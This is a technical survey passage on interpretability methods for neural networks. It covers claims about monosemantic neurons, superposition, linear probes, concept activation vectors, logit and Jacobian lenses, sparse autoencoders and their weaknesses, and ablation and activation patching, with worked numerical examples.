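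Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. 高允毅 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese-language news article on his essay, that fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round objects lower its activation. The older visualisations were misleading because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that optimised images tended to acquire whiskers and fur. The new label still needs testing on new images, because someone who looks for a property that cats and cars share will probably find one.

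The other classic example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as the network storing "car" in superposition for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. On his new account, as 高允毅 describes it, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, including many cars, and pass this information to both car and dog circuits. Cammarata adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

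Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer looked interpretable to the researchers who first studied it. Cammarata attributes this to architectural faults, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the neurons look messier than they were. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones, different neurons responded to specific kinds.

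*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic, reports that changing the activation function raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find. So even a layer full of legible neurons could contain features that the neurons' labels don't cover.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition by shrinking one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. 高允毅 reports that all ten were interpretable but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the idea that a network starts combining unrelated features whenever it runs short of neurons. It is weaker evidence against the toy model, because training in that model drops common features instead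 of overlapping them, and curves are common in photographs.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides contrary evidence from the same network. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors for angles that single neurons did not cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more uniform features. Cammarata doubts that such features are cleaner. According to 高允毅, Cammarata's measurements showed that features from sparse autoencoders responded to a range several times broader than the original neurons did.

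### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect something similar to what it already detects, and from there extends to something else. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least legible neurons, he found that they too had extended to things similar to what they already detected.

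Cammarata describes this as different from superposition in how much a researcher can learn from a mixture. If a network combines unrelated features only because they don't interfere, many other combinations would have worked equally well, so the one it has means little. But superposition need not be arbitrary. In the pentagon, the best neighbours are features that occur together, so grouping related things could help even a network that is short of space. Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure transfers between language models with different architectures and training, which we would not expect if features were packed at random. However, they describe the associations behind this structure as stable but not fully intelligible, which is less encouraging than Cammarata's account.

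For language models, Cammarata counts the "poles" of a neuron separately. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g is large and positive, the gate is open and the sign of u determines the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that g and u have four possible combinations of signs, which sometimes have quite different functions. Counting poles also affects the statistics, because a neuron with one topic on its positive side and another on its negative side counts as two poles with one job each, although a person labelling the whole neuron would give it two jobs.

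In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so comparing them doesn't show how much cleaner neurons are.

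Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation a researcher includes. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. An automatic tool also assigned this neuron some seemingly unrelated jobs. These were often cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text.

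### From what activates a neuron to what it does

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay in November with a more systematic study of one mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its MLP stages consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They began by testing whether weak activations matter. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If important features were spread thinly across thousands of weakly active neurons, removing those activations should have raised the loss much more. The result doesn't rule out superposition among the roughly 320 neurons per layer that remain on each token. The loss is also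 an average, so a small rise could hide large errors on a few tokens.

Tigges and colleagues then asked what role a neuron plays in the network, rather than whether the texts that activate it have a common theme. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others, but some were polysemantic even by this standard.

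A neuron that responds to inputs that seem unrelated can be easier to understand from its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the answers to two questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on when the neuron activates did not mention "John".

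This works because an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The new results don't contradict all the old ones. A researcher who sees only that the "John" neuron is active still can't tell whether the text concerns hacking or the Bible. The neuron's label has become clearer because it now describes the neuron's effect, so part of the improvement comes from using the network's structure to identify its features.

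Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. As with other detection tests against random text, an overly broad label could also pass.
- A simulator predicted strong activations token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, put the simulated activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It recovered 73% of the amount that could be restored. This is more demanding than a correlation, because errors count according to their effect on the model.
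- A model used a description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The description must therefore have captured something that strongly drives the neuron, though it could still have missed other causes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study of practical uses, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

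### What the sceptics dispute, and what would decide it

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also responding to the essay, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure could be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a short description of every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together.

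The number of neurons involved makes this a practical difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-MoE models, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read a 286,000-part explanation of a single token.

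The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it intact. inneratom-ai included this expert in the count and found that the original rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss. In two other MoE models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model from the original study.

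In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also objected that descriptions need to stay accurate on unusual inputs, because interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. The essay suggested testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The BERT neurons are a good reason to run such tests, since their apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

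Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts much of the case for neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She thinks superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. By contrast, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that neurons are polysemantic and argue that superposition also affects the weights between features.

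A fair test of neurons compares them with random directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that raters found patterns in random directions of BERT's activation space as often as in its neurons, and that Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar result for image networks in 2013. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, and their argument depends more on the gap between these and the neurons than on any absolute score. Ablation tests need the same comparison. If a researcher randomly rotated a layer's activations, kept the strongest 7.8% of the new coordinates and found the same small rise in loss, sparsity would be no reason to prefer neurons.

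The threshold for weak activations matters less if researchers weight each activation by its effect on the output. They could then ask judges whether a set of examples shows related functions, without telling them whether the examples come from one neuron or several. This would show how readily people find a common theme in an arbitrary mixture.

Recursive generalization also predicts the order in which a neuron comes to respond to different things during training. If a neuron reached "do it yourself" by way of "diy", saved copies of the model should show it responding to "diy" first, and Cammarata reports seeing such growth wherever he has looked. A harder test would be to have a researcher predict, from an early copy alone, what each neuron will respond to next. Explanations written once the outcome is known are less convincing, because a few steps of association can connect almost any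 two things, including rapeseed flowers and broccoli.

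## Finding features as directions in activation space

Even if most MLP neurons turn out to be interpretable, a transformer's layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, where individual axes have no special role. Researchers therefore have to look for features there as directions. Some methods start from a chosen concept, or from words in the model's vocabulary, and find the matching direction. Others learn thousands or millions of directions from the activations alone, and researchers label them afterwards.

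### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods assume that networks represent features as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The idea became popular through word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) shows how much such findings depend on the test. For example, GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

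The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute, because one linear feature confirms it, however many others are nonlinear. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

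How well a linear readout works can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a small transformer on moves from the board game Othello and then tried to read the state of the board from its activations. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white stone was right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readout instead distinguished stones belonging to the player about to move from those belonging to the opponent. A stone's colour depends on both its owner, in this sense, and whose turn it is. Combining the two works like exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute.

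### Writing a feature and reading it

A network might add a feature to its activations as a direction and yet leave it hard to read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate these two properties. Linear representation is the familiar sum of feature directions, h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + …, where z is a feature's strength and a is the vector the network writes for it. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b for which the inner product b·h is close to z. For feature i, the readout is

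b_i·h = (b_i·a_i)·z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (b_i·a_j)·z_j

so b_i has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features. It doesn't have to point the same way as a_i.

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" then read both features perfectly. A text with a "cat" strength of 2 and a "happy" strength of 1 produces the activations (2.6, 0.8), from which the probes recover 2 and 1. Using the "cat" vector itself as the probe would give 2.6, because "happy" adds 0.6 along the "cat" direction.

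The distinction also affects how many features fit into a layer. If at most k out of m possible features are active at once, classical results show that about k·log(m/k) neurons are enough when any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, and that about k²·log m are enough. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of simultaneously active features doubles the neurons needed with unrestricted decoding and quadruples them with linear decoding. Either way, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires. These results describe the best possible arrangement, which training may not find.

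### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a known concept. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations h, and trains a small classifier on them:

p(concept) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned vector w is the direction. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the concept.

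But the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading an answer that the network had already worked out. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. The network can't have learned the random tags, so any success must come from the probe memorising which word goes with which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

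| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is no better at the real task, but it can memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse the result. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify. Other researchers preferred to compare a probe with one trained on randomised inputs, but the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that the two criteria later turned out to be almost equivalent.

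A control task can't show whether the network uses the concept. In the toy network that computed "and", a linear probe could recover exclusive-or perfectly although the network never used it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found much the same in trained sentence models. Probes could recover a property that was irrelevant to the training task well above chance, even when it was distributed as random noise. Models with fewer dimensions did the task just as well but retained less of the irrelevant information, so spare capacity apparently lets a network keep information it doesn't need.

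To find out whether a network relies on a property, a researcher can take it away. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how much worse the model becomes at its main task. For a single direction w, the basic operation is a projection:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

After the projection, w·h′ is zero for every input. The network may represent the same property along other directions, so one projection is rarely enough to remove it. Each further projection risks removing other information that the network uses.

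### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, dealt with the question of use differently, by measuring how the network's output responds to movement along the direction. To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things, which can be as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations in some layer, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. The sensitivity of a class such as "zebra" to stripes on one photograph x is then

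S(x) = ∇h_zebra(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activation vector, h_zebra is the score for "zebra", and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the slope of that score along each axis. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The final result, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8.

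Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. A vector that passes this test can still reflect incidental associations in its example pictures. When they sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs often wear suits and ties.

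The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. The method also assumes that adding v adds the concept, but v comes from a classifier, so it is a direction for reading the concept rather than writing it. In the two-neuron example, a step of 1 along the probe for "cat" adds 1.56 units of "cat" but also removes 0.94 units of "happy", so a network that responded only to "happy" would appear sensitive to cats. A safer choice is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, which recovers the "cat" vector exactly if cats and happiness occur independently.

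### Reading activations as words

A language model already has a direction for every token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, the matrix W_U turns the residual stream into one score per token, and nothing prevents a researcher from applying that matrix earlier. The resulting list of likely tokens is called the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The method needs no training or labels, but it assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. In early layers that assumption tends to fail and the lens returns fragments of words. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output well, which is also its weakness. When a prompt asks about the colour of Mars, the tuned lens shows "red" from an early layer onwards and crowds out "Mars",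 the intermediate answer that a researcher would want to see.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. (The title refers to a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, on which the method does not depend.) A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number at the end of the network when one number in layer ℓ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables for a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens and averaged them over the sequences, over every position t at which the change could occur, and over every position t′, from t onwards, at which it could have an effect:

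J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers with one linear step, and the output is again a ranked list of tokens. Averaging separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a particular context. Suppose a small push along some direction changes the score of "Mars" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, and the score of "red" by 3, 0 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens shows "Mars".

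For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the model's activations along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random alternative produced the corresponding answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

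Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that swapping "spider" worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, "8". In that case, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A readout doesn't show that the model is using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task. When they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens therefore has the same limitation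 as a probe, and only the intervention showed which tasks depended on the direction.

In a comparison of the three lenses, the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts most reliably, and removing its directions disturbed the output about twice as much on two-step questions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that predicting the output and exposing the steps towards it are different aims. Its clearest limitation is the vocabulary, since a concept such as prompt injection has no single token and appears as "prompt" and "injection" separately. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three relate. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

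*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports reproducing the paper's core claims on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. On the measures in Anthropic's comparison, most of its advantage over the logit lens seems to come from counting effects on later tokens, since versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The review distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and classes the J-lens as a method for finding variables.

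Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because certain token positions contribute very erratic slopes and the J-lens weights all positions equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a revised version, the J++ lens, in a note in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious tokens and uses the modified slope calculation introduced in an earlier variant, the R-lens. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It is still one linear map per layer onto single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name remains hard to detect.

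Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's activations, or their own, as part of the input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues include one such method, LatentQA, in their survey. An oracle can describe relationships and concepts that take several words to express, which no lens can do. But it takes more resources to build, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it may confabulate, giving a fluent answer with no basis in the activation. An oracle could also infer the text's topic from the activation and guess the rest, so a correct answer is stronger evidence if nobody could have inferred it from the text alone.

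### Learning a dictionary without labels

Probes require the researcher to think of the concept first, and lenses are limited to the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It takes an activation vector x, converts it into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|

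The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Researchers call the entries of z latents. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The columns usually have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise make the second term negligible by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

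Suppose a dictionary has three directions, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and b_dec is zero. The activation x = (1.8, 2.4) can then be described exactly as 1.8·d1 + 2.4·d2 or as 3·d3. The sparsity penalty is 4.2 for the first description and 3 for the second, so the loss is lower for the second, which uses a single latent.

The encoder still has to find that description. If it uses the same three directions as the decoder, its raw scores for the latents are 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the result depends on which scores it keeps.

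| Rule for keeping latents | Latent activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1.8, 2.4, 3 | (3.6, 4.8) |
| ReLU, bias of −2.4 on each | 0, 0, 0.6 | (0.36, 0.48) |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0, 0, 3 | (1.8, 2.4) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2.5 | 0, 0, 3 | (1.8, 2.4) |

With no bias, all three latents are active and the reconstruction is twice as large as it should be. A bias large enough to turn off the wrong latents also shrinks the right one. The penalty shrinks it further, because (3 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2, not at the true value of 3. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping the k highest scores unchanged and setting the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. But they use the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated its context. JumpReLU autoencoders keep every score above a learned threshold, also unchanged, so the number of active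 latents can vary. Their penalty is based on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations. Because that number changes in jumps, training has to approximate the penalty's slope.

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023 in Anthropic's online research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, brought the method wide attention. It applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Its best-known dictionary had 4,096 latents, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images, and artificially increasing its activation made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers. Others related to deception, flattery and security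 flaws in code. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Which features a dictionary contains

These results left open whether the latents are the model's own units or a by-product of the training objective. Barez and colleagues list duplicates, splitting, absorption and instability among the method's known problems, and each makes it harder to treat a dictionary as a list of what the network represents.

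Splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides what a smaller one treats as a single feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger dictionary. One of the three responded specifically to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. Splitting can therefore reveal real detail, but it also means the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and no size has yet stood out as the natural one.

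Absorption is more misleading. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described it in latents that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. A latent for words that begin with S might activate on nearly all of them but not on "short", because another latent, specific to "short", already represents the initial S. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s is the direction for an initial S, w is the direction for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. If the dictionary has separate latents for s and w, the penalty is 2. If its "short" latent points along s + w, only that latent needs to activate, with a value of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 and the reconstruction is still perfect. The label "begins with S" would then look right in every example that activates the first latent, but nobody could predict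 from the label which S words the latent misses.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. With 131,000 latents, only about 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with a ReLU and the usual sparsity penalty. They concluded that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. Two runs could each have found a different part of a much larger set of real features, but even then, a latent's presence in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model treats it as a unit.

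Some latents seem meaningful but don't depend on anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues, also in 2025, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random and found that automatic labels for the latents scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network preserves much of the structure in its input text, so a latent in an untrained network can activate on a single word and have a clear, accurate label. Researchers therefore need to compare these scores with those from a random network, just as they need to compare labels for neurons with labels for random directions.

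A different measure does separate trained models from random ones. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik trained dictionaries for a layer's inputs and outputs together, so that each output latent would depend on as few input latents as possible. Trained language models allowed considerably sparser connections than the same models with random weights. This suggests that training changes how features affect each other in a way that the labels of individual latents don't reflect.

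### What a dictionary leaves out

Reconstructions are never exact, and even a small error can make a language model's predictions much worse. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Language models improve so slowly with extra compute that a small increase in loss can be equivalent to removing most of the compute used to train them. A more common score compares the loss with that of a model whose activations have all been set to zero, but that model is so bad that almost any dictionary scores well.

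Squared error also gives priority to the parts of an activation that vary most, which may not be the parts that most affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues divided a concept's activation pattern into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct more than 90% of the variance and still lose most of what determined the answer. This is one reason for the objection that dictionaries describe a model's activations rather than the model itself.

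Curved features are harder still, because a dictionary is a collection of straight lines. If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51° apart. A dictionary might assign a correctly labelled latent to each day, but the list of latents would not show that the days form a cycle, or that adding three days corresponds to a turn of about 154°. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B use for the numbers in two-digit additions. Someone examining the latents for individual numbers could easily conclude that the model had memorised each number separately.

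### Tests against simpler methods

By 2025, researchers were comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the autoencoders mostly did poorly. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University, tested how well different methods could detect whether a text contains a concept and steer Gemma 2 models to write about that concept. For detection, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.94, and sparse autoencoders scored about 0.70. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders did worse than several methods that use labelled examples.

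Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar findings in March 2025, after testing ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks of a kind absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect on both the familiar requests and the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe on a single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse on these jailbreaks. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent that no choice of latents could recover. After these results, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower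 priority.

Defenders attribute the steering results to how the experimenters chose their latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed in 2025 that a latent that activates on a concept often has little effect on whether the model writes about it. Once they removed latents with weak effects on the output, steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with methods trained on labelled data. This reply is convincing for steering, but it doesn't address the failure on harmful intent, where the information was missing from the reconstruction.

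A broader defence is that these tests measured the wrong thing. Someone who already has labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe and doesn't need a dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The DeepMind team had one positive result of this kind, using latents to notice accidental patterns in a dataset that a probe might exploit. Success at discovery is harder to measure, though, because there is no list of unknown concepts to check the results against. A fair test would have to count how many discoveries survive an independent check, and how many a person would have made by reading the data or asking a language model to summarise it.

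According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sparse autoencoders have become a valuable tool at Anthropic for studying worrying behaviour in transcripts, but they are unwieldy. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the new one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

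They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two kinds of autoencoder on a larger set of turns. It preferred the averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it chose correctly 74% of the time with the averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, partly because the ordinary latents often revealed specific phrases. Both tests measure how well the latents describe a text, and neither compares them with a summary written by a language model that has read the transcript.

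## Finding the parts that cause an output

A part of a network can carry a clear feature without affecting the output. For example, the neuron h1 in the toy network for "and" carries a clear feature, but its output weight is zero. To test whether a part affects the output, researchers change its activation, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the new output with the original.

### Choosing a replacement value

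Ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. The three common replacements rely on different assumptions.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This assumes that zero is neutral, but later parts may rely on the usual average activation as if it were a constant bias.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of reference inputs. It removes information that varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they have in common, so the result depends on the set.
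- Resample ablation copies the activation from a run on another input. The network really does produce this value, but the copy removes only what differs between the two inputs.

The toy network for "or" computes h1 − h2. With both inputs on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 1. Setting h2 to zero raises the output to 2. Setting it to its average over the four possible inputs, 0.25, gives 1.75. Resampling h2 from a run with one input on gives 2, and resampling it from another run with both on leaves the output at 1. The apparent importance of h2 therefore ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the replacement value. No real input makes h1 equal to 2 and h2 equal to 0, so even a value taken from a real run can create a combination that never occurs in normal use.

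### Activation patching

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
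3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the stored clean one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

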